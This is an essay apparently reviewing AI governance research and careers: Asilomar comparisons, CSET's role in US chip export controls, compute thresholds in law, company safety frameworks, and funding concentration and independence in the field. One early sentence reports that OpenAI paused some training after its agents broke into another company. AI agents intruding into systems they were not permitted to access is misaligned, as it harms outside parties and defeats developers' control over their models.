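| The main public funder could impose the guidelines | Private investors pay for most of the work | A government or the chip suppliers can withhold something developers need |
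| The field was small and social pressure worked | There are few leading companies, but some are in rival countries | Each can check what the others are doing |
| Scientists could list the experiments that worried them | Dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly during training | Developers agree on what to stop and when to restart |

The first row has changed a lot since 2015, when Grace noted that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, which suggests that many of them don't expect a voluntary agreement to be enough.

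The other rows are much less encouraging. Fountain is right that biologists faced a collective action problem in 1974, since any who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival, but theirs was much easier to solve. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into another company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). However, one company stopping temporarily after an accident is very different from all of them stopping together.

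A more recent pause in biology supports the same conclusion. In December 2024 scientists, including some who had been working towards it, urged their colleagues never to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because immune systems might not recognise them. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes their success so far to five conditions, including a small field, no commercial investment and no country trying to create mirror life first. Mint suggests that the pause needed all five, which one case can't show. But Asilomar shared some of these conditions, which makes it more likely that money and national rivalry are the real obstacles to similar restraint in AI.

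So Asilomar is better evidence for how to restart risky work than for how to get competitors to stop. AI companies could copy its graded precautions, and the habit of revising them, without first solving the problem of competition. The table's judgements are still debatable, because historians can't test what would have happened in 1974 without the NIH. Failures are sometimes easier to use than successes because, as Hatz argues, a case can serve as a warning even when it differs a lot from AI.

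### Moving from biosecurity, science policy or safety regulation

People who have worked on these older problems have skills that AI governance needs, though there is little public evidence on how many move into the field or how well they do. Biosecurity has the most direct overlap. Someone who has worked in a high-containment laboratory knows which steps in making a virus are hard, and a test of an AI model's knowledge may miss those steps. They are also used to deciding what is too dangerous to publish. In April 2026 more than 100 experts from research, government and the AI industry met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, and the organisers published *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The meeting shows that there is interest in such expertise, but it doesn't show how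 many jobs there are.

More of a safety regulator's daily work may carry over. Several studies in Hatz's review borrow from aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where a company may have to show that a risk is below a set limit before it can go ahead. A former aviation investigator could help decide which AI accidents and near misses companies must report. Someone who has assessed drug trials knows how a company can make weak evidence look strong. They would have to get used to a product that has far more possible uses than a drug and that its maker may change several times a year.

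People who have worked in science policy know how to turn a vague worry into a question that a committee can answer before it votes, as the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did. Science policy staff also have government experience, which AI governance employers find scarce. A course or fellowship can usually teach them enough about AI for a policy job.

A biosecurity specialist should be slower to switch to AI governance than a general science adviser, because 80,000 Hours considers pandemic prevention short of people too. The specialist might do more good in a job that covers both fields, such as testing whether AI models help people make pathogens, because it would be hard to find a replacement with the same laboratory experience.

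## Has the research changed what governments and companies do?

Governments and AI companies have adopted several measures that AI governance researchers had already developed. The clearest examples are American controls on chip exports to China, laws that apply to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and AI companies' own safety frameworks. Researchers contributed to all three, though it is hard to say how much difference they made. Governments or companies have since weakened parts of each.

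### The chip controls of October 2022

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, granted $55 million over five years for a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). It made the grant in large part because of CSET's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET that August.

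CSET's researchers looked for the step in making advanced chips that China would find hardest to copy. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) picked photolithography, which prints tiny circuit patterns onto silicon, because only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) added that one firm made a few dozen of these machines a year at $116 million each, so they would be hard to steal or smuggle. Two months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) concluded that China would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced chip factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell it equipment.

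Carrick Flynn, who had written in 2017 that hardly anyone knew which AI policies to recommend, now had a specific proposal. He thought controls on general AI software would fail because companies give most of it away online. He also thought controls on chips would backfire unless controls on the machines that make them came first, because Chinese buyers would pay Chinese firms to replace the missing chips. The United States had already stopped Intel from supplying processors for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. China installed its own processors instead, and TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world for two years.

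Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) turned these ideas into a decision tree for officials. He advised the United States and its allies to deny China the machines, then monitor chip exports and block only dangerous uses, such as designing nuclear weapons or mass surveillance. He wanted ordinary commercial sales to continue because China's dependence on imported chips would give the democracies leverage.

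Some of CSET's staff then went into government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reconstructed what followed, partly from officials' accounts. Matheny became a deputy assistant to the president. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran technology policy at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. His team settled on its approach by the summer of 2021 and had a first plan by the end of the year. But the government didn't announce the controls until 7 October 2022, mostly because the Treasury and the Commerce Department resisted.

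Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology. Research by CSET and by a congressional commission on AI suggested that China lacked the expertise to build the machines, so catching up would be very hard. This is the best evidence that CSET's written work mattered, because the research addressed the point on which officials disagreed. But it may not have decided the argument. According to the Carnegie Endowment, President Biden thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

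The rule he approved also differed a lot from what CSET had recommended:

| | CSET briefs, 2020 and 2021 | US controls of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Deny them to China, together with allies | Denied them, at first without the main allies |
| Advanced chips | Allow most commercial sales and block dangerous users | Restricted sales to all Chinese buyers |
| Order | Machines first, then targeted controls on chips | Both at once |
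| Aim | Keep China dependent on imports | Get as far ahead of China as possible |

Biden's officials chose the harsher aim because a lead of two chip generations no longer seemed safe. They believed that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that enough older chips could do the work of new ones. But the Treasury's worry about pushing China towards self-sufficiency was close to Flynn's own warning, so both sides of the argument could have cited CSET.

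Others had also pushed for controls. According to CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, the congressional commission and a second Washington think tank made similar proposals about equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* credits President Trump with an earlier decision to keep the most advanced Dutch machines out of China. The Pentagon feared that China's armed forces were catching up. These causes overlap, since Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET, and the commission's director of research later worked on the controls with Chhabra.

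Timing also mattered. In political science, a policy window is a short period when a government is able and willing to adopt a new measure. In August 2022 China reacted angrily when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and one official said this "enabled us to pull the trigger". CSET couldn't have foreseen that, but officials already had a plan ready.

I think CSET probably made the controls come sooner and work better, mainly through the people it had gathered and trained, as Dafoe's theory predicts. I am less confident that the United States would have done nothing without it.

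The government tightened the controls in October 2023, when it started judging chips by total performance and performance per unit of area, which brought some gaming chips under the rule. Donald Trump's second administration has been more willing to bargain. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, bypassed the bureaucracy and made deals with the president in person. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers. This is closer to the sales Khan wanted to allow in 2021, though Trump's reasons seem to have been commercial.

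### Computing thresholds in law

The second example is a threshold based on computing power. Regulators who worry about the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before training is finished. Researchers suggested using the amount of computing power used in training, because developers know it in advance and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers from GovAI, AI companies and elsewhere, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of where a government might set the threshold.

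In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of its safety tests. The match is striking, but two groups could have picked 10²⁶ separately, because it was a natural choice for anyone who wanted a round number just above what the largest known models had used. The idea of a threshold could also have reached the White House by more than one route. OpenAI's leaders had publicly suggested one based on capability or computing power that May, and Ben Buchanan, who had come from CSET, worked on AI policy at the White House.

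The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Researchers seem to have convinced officials to measure computing power, but they presumably haven't established how much is dangerous, since the two governments chose different thresholds. GovAI's role in Europe is better documented at the next stage, when officials had to apply the law. GovAI reports that its staff gave the European Commission's research centre expert opinions on the Act's scope.

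The link between research and policy is easiest to trace in California. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that builds on the report. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, the senator behind both bills was going to try again with or without a report.

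Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The threshold remains in state law, and New York's RAISE Act also uses one.

A threshold based on training compute may not stay useful for long. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow quickly. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computing each time it answers a question (inference scaling), which a training threshold doesn't count. GovAI's researchers studied this problem in 2025, when the AI Act's threshold was already law.

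### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The non-profit METR had helped to develop the idea. Anthropic loosely based the policy's "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version specified the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development.

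OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. They agreed to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The idea had come from a small non-profit and one company eight months earlier.

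This is quicker than the chip controls, but the researchers are harder to separate from the people they were supposed to influence. Anthropic's founders already worried about catastrophic risk, and some of them might have written a similar policy without METR. Other companies had a reason to publish something because the British government had asked for their safety policies before its 2023 summit. A company may also hope that a voluntary policy will delay a stricter law.

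In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop training unless it could be sure the AI was safe. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on published plans and risk reports. It also has a procedure for outside review and an appendix on competitors. Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July.

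GovAI's researchers anticipated this problem. In 2025, while advising companies on their frameworks, they studied and raised concerns about policies that let a company lower its safeguards when a competitor releases a model. I can't think of a clearer case of companies yielding to commercial pressure after researchers gave the right people the right warning.

The frameworks have had more effect on law. GovAI says they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators could require something that leading companies already did, which made it harder for those companies to call it impossible. But SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They still decide what goes in it, so a promise to stop, the most demanding part of the original idea, remains voluntary.

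### Why impact is hard to show

Historians can rarely tell from the record how much difference a researcher made. If the United States had a 60% chance of adopting chip controls by the end of 2022 without CSET and an 80% chance with it, CSET would deserve credit for 20 percentage points. If the chance without CSET was 78%, it would deserve credit for only two. Historians would find the same briefs, testimony and rule in both cases.

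Comparing the United States with countries that had no CSET wouldn't help much, because those countries differ in many other ways and American officials press their allies to adopt similar controls.

Delay makes the influence of research harder to judge. Almost three years passed between Khan's first brief and the October 2022 rule. In that time AI improved sharply, relations with China got worse, and the presidency changed hands, each of which made controls more likely. Researchers can't easily show how much their work from 2019 added, and they can't yet know whether what they published last year will matter.

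People also tend to study successes. CSET says it had published more than 120 reports by the time its funding passed $100 million, and most are much less famous than the ones on chips. This focus on successes makes it hard to check the warning experts gave 80,000 Hours that much of this research may prove useless. 80,000 Hours advises researchers to ask others in the field which topics are most promising, but those people have the same trouble telling what worked. Even a think tank that could prove it caused the chip controls might not know whether the controls made a catastrophe less likely.

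### What better evidence would look like

Organisations usually report what they did. GovAI's account of its policy work in 2025 covers events, roundtables, feedback to companies and meetings with policymakers. This gives donors useful evidence that officials will talk to GovAI, but much less evidence about which decisions would have been different without its work.

Interviews with officials could help show whether the research had influence, especially interviews with those who opposed the policies that were adopted. The researchers and the former NSC staff who pushed for chip controls have reason to praise the research behind the controls. A Treasury official who opposed them has less reason to flatter CSET. If that official remembered having no answer to CSET's evidence about chipmaking machines, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence, whereas never having heard of it would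 count against influence.

Drafting histories are better evidence still, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Someone could look for the first government document that mentions 10²⁶ operations and ask its author where the number came from. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a promising case because its drafters published several versions. A reader could check which of GovAI's suggestions appeared between drafts and which ones the drafters rejected.

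Released records can fill some of the gaps. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records from a freedom of information request that show Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET and had him help craft AI policy. The documents establish that CSET's people were involved, but they would need to include arguments over particular rules to show that CSET's people changed those rules.

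Rejected proposals are useful too, and anyone can check them. Khan's 2021 brief recommended much more than export controls:

| Recommendation | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| Deny China advanced chipmaking machines | Did so from October 2022 |
| Pay for new chip factories in the United States | Passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with $52.7 billion for semiconductors |
| Broadly allow commercial chip sales to China | Blocked sales of the most advanced chips, then relaxed this in part |
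| Cut tariffs that harm the chip industry | Raised many tariffs |
| Make it easier for foreign engineers to stay | Passed no major reform |

The government mostly took the advice to be tough on China or bring factories home, and left aside the advice to allow freer trade or more immigration. The arms control strategists of the 1960s seem to have had the same experience. A think tank that looked only at the first two rows would greatly overrate its influence.

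Before publishing a report, think tank researchers could also write down how likely they think the policy is to be adopted without the report, and ask a few outsiders to do the same. These forecasts would often be wrong, but they would be made before anyone knew the result. This would take little effort, and I don't know why it isn't normal practice.

### Can the work do harm?

Stronger evidence that researchers have influence gives them more reason to worry about using it badly. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses effective altruist think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to present AI as a new arms race.

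Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET lend some support to this criticism. In 2019 it worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It hoped CSET would make them more careful. Three years later, officials from CSET helped adopt a policy that aimed for the largest possible lead.

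Supporters of keeping chips from China can argue that a country that is well ahead has time to slow down and make its systems safe. That only works if companies use the time. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge because of competitors, and several of its closest competitors are American, so keeping chips from China doesn't reduce the competition from them.

The controls may also have made China try harder to produce its own chips. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* warned that they probably would, and that they would confirm Beijing's belief that the United States wanted to hold it back. China has since retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that other countries need.

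In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra replies that the break came earlier, when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. The subsidies support him, since Khan put them at $15 billion a year before the controls existed. Diplomacy also continued, and Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali five weeks after the announcement and set up a new high-level channel. So the controls didn't start the rivalry or end the talks, but they could still have made the rivalry worse. I think it's an open question whether any such harm outweighed the benefit of delaying China's AI, and a career adviser who presents the controls simply as a success is skipping that question.

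Early rules can also lock in mistakes. 80,000 Hours points out that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided report. It gives the American opioid crisis as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mostly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegal fentanyl had become the main cause. An AI law that covers only very large training runs could miss the danger in the same way.

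So far, though, AI policies have been easier to undo than Flynn feared in 2017. Biden's executive order lasted 15 months and Anthropic's pause pledge lasted 29. The AI Act will be harder to repeal than an executive order or a company's promise. But the first rules to be dropped were ones that powerful people found burdensome. A bad rule that suits a large company might last much longer, so researchers should probably worry more about such rules.

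Another danger is false comfort. 80,000 Hours warns that people in AI policy can give the impression that somebody is managing the risks when nobody is. Newsom similarly thought the bill he vetoed could give the public a false sense of security. The company frameworks could have the same effect. A legislator who read 16 companies' promises in 2024 not to deploy models that were too dangerous might reasonably have decided to work on something else.

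The best reply is that a public promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Anthropic's change of policy made the news because the old policy was in writing. Without the pledge, the company would have been just as free to continue, and nobody would have noticed. I find this fairly convincing, provided that someone checks whether companies keep their promises. If nobody does, the documents give false comfort and mostly help the companies.

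Another risk is that AI safety becomes tied to one political party, which 80,000 Hours worries would make it easier for opponents to dismiss. The fate of Biden's order suggests that they will. 80,000 Hours advises people entering government to rule out actions that might have a very bad effect, get training, learn from more experienced colleagues, and take on projects that match their abilities. People who are unsure whether their ideas are good have a reason to start with research, because others can criticise a report before a government acts on it and any damage is done.

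## Does dependence on one movement and a few funders distort the field?

Few readers of AI governance research are free to say that a report is wrong, so bad reports are more likely to go unchallenged. One couple provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, many researchers met through effective altruism, and people who might object often hope for a grant or a job from the same funders and organizations.

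### One donor at most stages

Weronika Zurek guessed in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding for AI safety was "likely way over 50%". The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) support her. (Manifund runs a website where donors pay for small projects.)

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
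| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight other funders | $62 million | $238 million |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Without the $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks in general, its 2025 share is 67%. These shares are all rough because many of the numbers are best guesses, some money appears twice when one funder passes it to another, and there is no separate total for governance research.

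The fall to 54% also makes the field look more independent than it is. Coefficient's main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The second-largest funder on the list, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants or given researchers a way to apply for one.

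A newcomer could read 80,000 Hours, take a BlueDot course, spend three months at GovAI and then join a congressional office through Horizon. Coefficient or its main backers have funded all four organisations. BlueDot alone received $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, which might later hire this person, have also received money from Coefficient.

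Few people decide where the money goes. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on teams that focus on AI, according to Manifund. Critics complain that governance grantmakers have little advocacy experience. A grantmaker told Zurek that this matters less than it seems, because policy results are so slow and unclear that even advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked. If so, grantmakers also rarely learn which of their grants worked, and it seems better to spread the decisions among people with different backgrounds.

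Coefficient Giving accepts part of this criticism. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that Coefficient was slow to see the growing value of technical safety research, some of which a smaller fund was already paying for. It also says that Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz and Tuna started, turns down some outstanding opportunities. Certain conservative policy groups, for example, may not be a good fit. Coefficient claims that it can usually offer other donors projects that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. That estimate may be too high, since Coefficient was trying to recruit donors at the time. But if it's even roughly right, some of the best projects go unfunded because of who the main donor is.

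Without Coefficient Giving, though, the field would probably be much smaller rather than more balanced. Coefficient dominates partly because so few other donors have been interested. Philanthropists spent roughly $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, which Coefficient estimates was about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024.

### The Horizon controversy

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, had effectively created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI.

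Critics thought a licensing law might benefit companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the fellows' position a conflict of interest.

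Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Several of the offices said their own senior staff supervised the fellows. One of the three senators' fellows worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones.

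The evidence for a financial motive is weak. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant and received no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", and Congress still hasn't passed a licensing law.

The complaint about openness is more convincing. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also promised not to expect any particular worldview. That wording later disappeared from Horizon's website. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. He asked them to keep it off the public internet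 and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. That is a fair reason not to publish it, but a weaker justification for showing it to staff who help write laws.

Fellows could also influence policy even if nobody screens them or tells them what to think. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to hear of the programme and apply. A senator who takes on one of these fellows gets a capable adviser with a particular set of priorities, and may not realise that other experts would have different ones. David Skaggs, a former congressman, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. That seems reasonable and would burden Horizon very little.

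Zwetsloot's best defence is that Congress has too few experts of its own. He said he would prefer permanent staff, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them. If Horizon closed, many offices would have to rely on whoever else offered help, including AI companies, which can afford to offer a lot.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated Stretton's criticism and added that Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon takes no money from governments or companies, according to the grants website fundsforNGOs, but this doesn't answer critics whose main worry is a philanthropist.

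Officials in the second Trump administration have been blunter. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would suit it. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism when it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Neither attack is much evidence about the quality of think tanks' research. But a Republican staffer who hears enough such attacks may stop reading reports by anyone with ties to the movement.

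### Do researchers think too much alike?

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from insiders. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes where much of the study of existential risk began. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. They meant a mixture of the hope that technology will transform humanity, the moral view that more happy lives are always better, and longtermism.

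These ideas are built into the usual definition of existential risk. If humanity survived for a million years in comfort but never left Earth, someone who thinks our potential lies in settling the galaxy could call this an existential catastrophe, while most people would probably call it a success. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of what the future should contain, and wanted the public to have more say over which risks to take.

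When they released the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that some senior colleagues had tried to stop them, largely for fear of offending funders. This is their own account, and the colleagues may also have thought the paper was poor. But if researchers believe criticism could cost them a grant, some will keep quiet, even if no funder has ever punished a critic.

Researchers' public statements sometimes affect funders' decisions. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026 because of a researcher's public statements, which it said were contrary to its values. A donor is entitled to do that, and the statements may have deserved it. But such decisions would worry other researchers less if they had many other donors to ask.

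In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community forms its beliefs. They analysed web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and concluded that recruitment and research reinforce each other. A forum post persuades a student that AI is dangerous, a career adviser suggests a course, and the student later writes research that persuades the next student. Ahmed and colleagues called the result an epistemic community, a term Emanuel Adler had used for the arms control strategists of the 1960s.

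Their study explains well how the beliefs spread, but it can't show whether they are true. Climate scientists also recruit students, share assumptions and cite one another. To show that the culture distorts AI safety research, somebody would need to compare it with another field, or find conclusions that insiders accept and equally informed outsiders reject.

The field's institutions overlap a great deal. GovAI lists on its board Toby Ord, who made the 1 in 10 estimate of existential risk from AI; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead Cambridge's work on existential risk; and Helen Toner, the interim director of CSET. New funds don't necessarily bring in new people to judge the work. Lightcone Commons, which expects to give out about $45 million in its first round, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander among its evaluators. All three have been writing for the same circle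 of readers for well over a decade.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies more to strategy research than to policy research. Righetti estimated deaths from bioterrorism, and people can agree that more such deaths would be bad whether or not they want a galactic civilisation. Research on what humanity should aim for after it builds superintelligence relies much more on values that most people may not share.

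### Present harms and future ones

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, objected to the field's priorities in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They also argued that engineering alone can't make AI safe, because a system's effects on people depend on who controls it and how they use it. A company or government could use even a perfectly obedient AI to mistreat people.

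This is a strong argument against leaving AI safety to engineers, but it also comes close to supporting AI governance. Dafoe had said in 2018 that institutions mattered as much as technique. The disagreement is over what the institutions should deal with first.

Raji listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy among the problems that need attention now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Congress might give AI "one shot" before losing interest. If he's right, a hearing about extinction may replace one about faulty software that denies people loans. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both.

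Members of the public seem able to worry about both AI catastrophe and immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. Venkatasubramanian could still be right about Congress, because a committee chair, unlike a survey respondent, has to choose which bill gets a vote before the summer recess.

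Some measures help with both kinds of harm. A law that protects whistleblowers, for instance, is useful whether an employee has found a biased hiring tool or a model that helps people make a virus. Other measures address one concern but conflict with another. Somebody who fears that a few companies have too much power may want anyone to be able to download the best models, which somebody who fears bioterrorism may oppose.

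By 2025 the two camps differed less in their daily work than in their rhetoric. Lazar himself co-wrote a paper that year with GovAI researchers on how to hold someone responsible when an AI agent breaks the law. GovAI also lists studies of AI's effects on jobs and legal work. The complaint that governance researchers ignore the present is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023, and someone who joins the field to prevent extinction may spend a year studying AI's effects on employment.

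### Working for the companies

Three people who helped make AI governance a career later took jobs at AI companies. Miles Brundage went to OpenAI, Allan Dafoe to Google DeepMind and Karnofsky to Anthropic.

Governance researchers have good reasons to join an AI company. Staff see test results that outsiders don't, can change a safety policy before the company publishes it, and may be the only people in a meeting who object to a launch. But even when the company ignores them, it can tell legislators and job applicants that respected safety experts work there. Salaries and shares also give the researchers a reason to believe that the company is doing more good than harm.

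Several have decided they could do more outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. Brundage left that October after six years. He wanted to publish more freely, and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI.

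These resignations show that some well-placed insiders found their influence too small or the restrictions on them too tight. They don't show how common this is, because employees who think they're succeeding have little reason to announce it, and some who leave unhappy have signed agreements not to talk. The two men's warnings were also taken more seriously because they had worked at OpenAI, which is some reason to take such a job.

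Outside researchers face a milder version of the same problem. In 2025 GovAI gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks, which it can't do well without their cooperation. A company may not share its next draft with a researcher who has embarrassed it. GovAI still published its concerns about companies lowering their safeguards to match competitors, so the need for access evidently hasn't stopped it from criticizing them. Self-censorship would be harder to notice.

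### What the organisations have changed

The most obvious remedy is to find more donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year the organization began helping other funders at scale. Many of the organization's leading grantees now want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

Suppose a think tank won't take more than half its budget from Coefficient. If other donors give it $400,000, Coefficient can give at most $400,000, and every extra dollar from another donor lets Coefficient give one more. This makes small donors unusually valuable, but if one of them withdraws $100,000, the think tank may have to give up $100,000 from Coefficient too. Directors also have to spend more time raising money, which leaves less time for research.

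New donors have their own interests. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the company whose models its grantees might criticise. Zurek expects that a stock market listing by Anthropic would bring in far more money than the field is ready to manage, and much of it would presumably come from people who got rich there. Replacing one philanthropist with several owners of AI companies could diversify the field's funding but worsen its conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, which protects its independence but rules out some of the richest people who care about the subject.

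Coefficient has tried to address its own conflict of interest. In October 2026, according to Manifund, it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient loses no money if a policy hurts those companies. The investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, and any profits will buy mosquito nets instead of funding AI research. Giving away the shares doesn't remove the friendships and shared beliefs that also connect funders with companies.

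Hiring from outside effective altruism should bring in more disagreement. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, so it is probably reaching well beyond the movement. It also wants its applied track to attract people with experience in other fields. But newcomers may not share the organisation's goals, and the grantmaker who spoke to Zurek thought it was usually better to hire a committed young person than an experienced outsider. An organisation that always does this, however, will hear few objections to its basic assumptions.

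Many organisations have also changed how they talk. In its early years, GovAI wanted to help *humanity* capture the benefits of AI and manage the risks. In 2025, its stated mission was to "help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". In his introduction to that year's report, Ben Garfinkel first asks how to make sure that valuable AI systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely", then turns to harms such as economic disruption and threats to national security. He doesn't mention extinction, existential risk or effective altruism.

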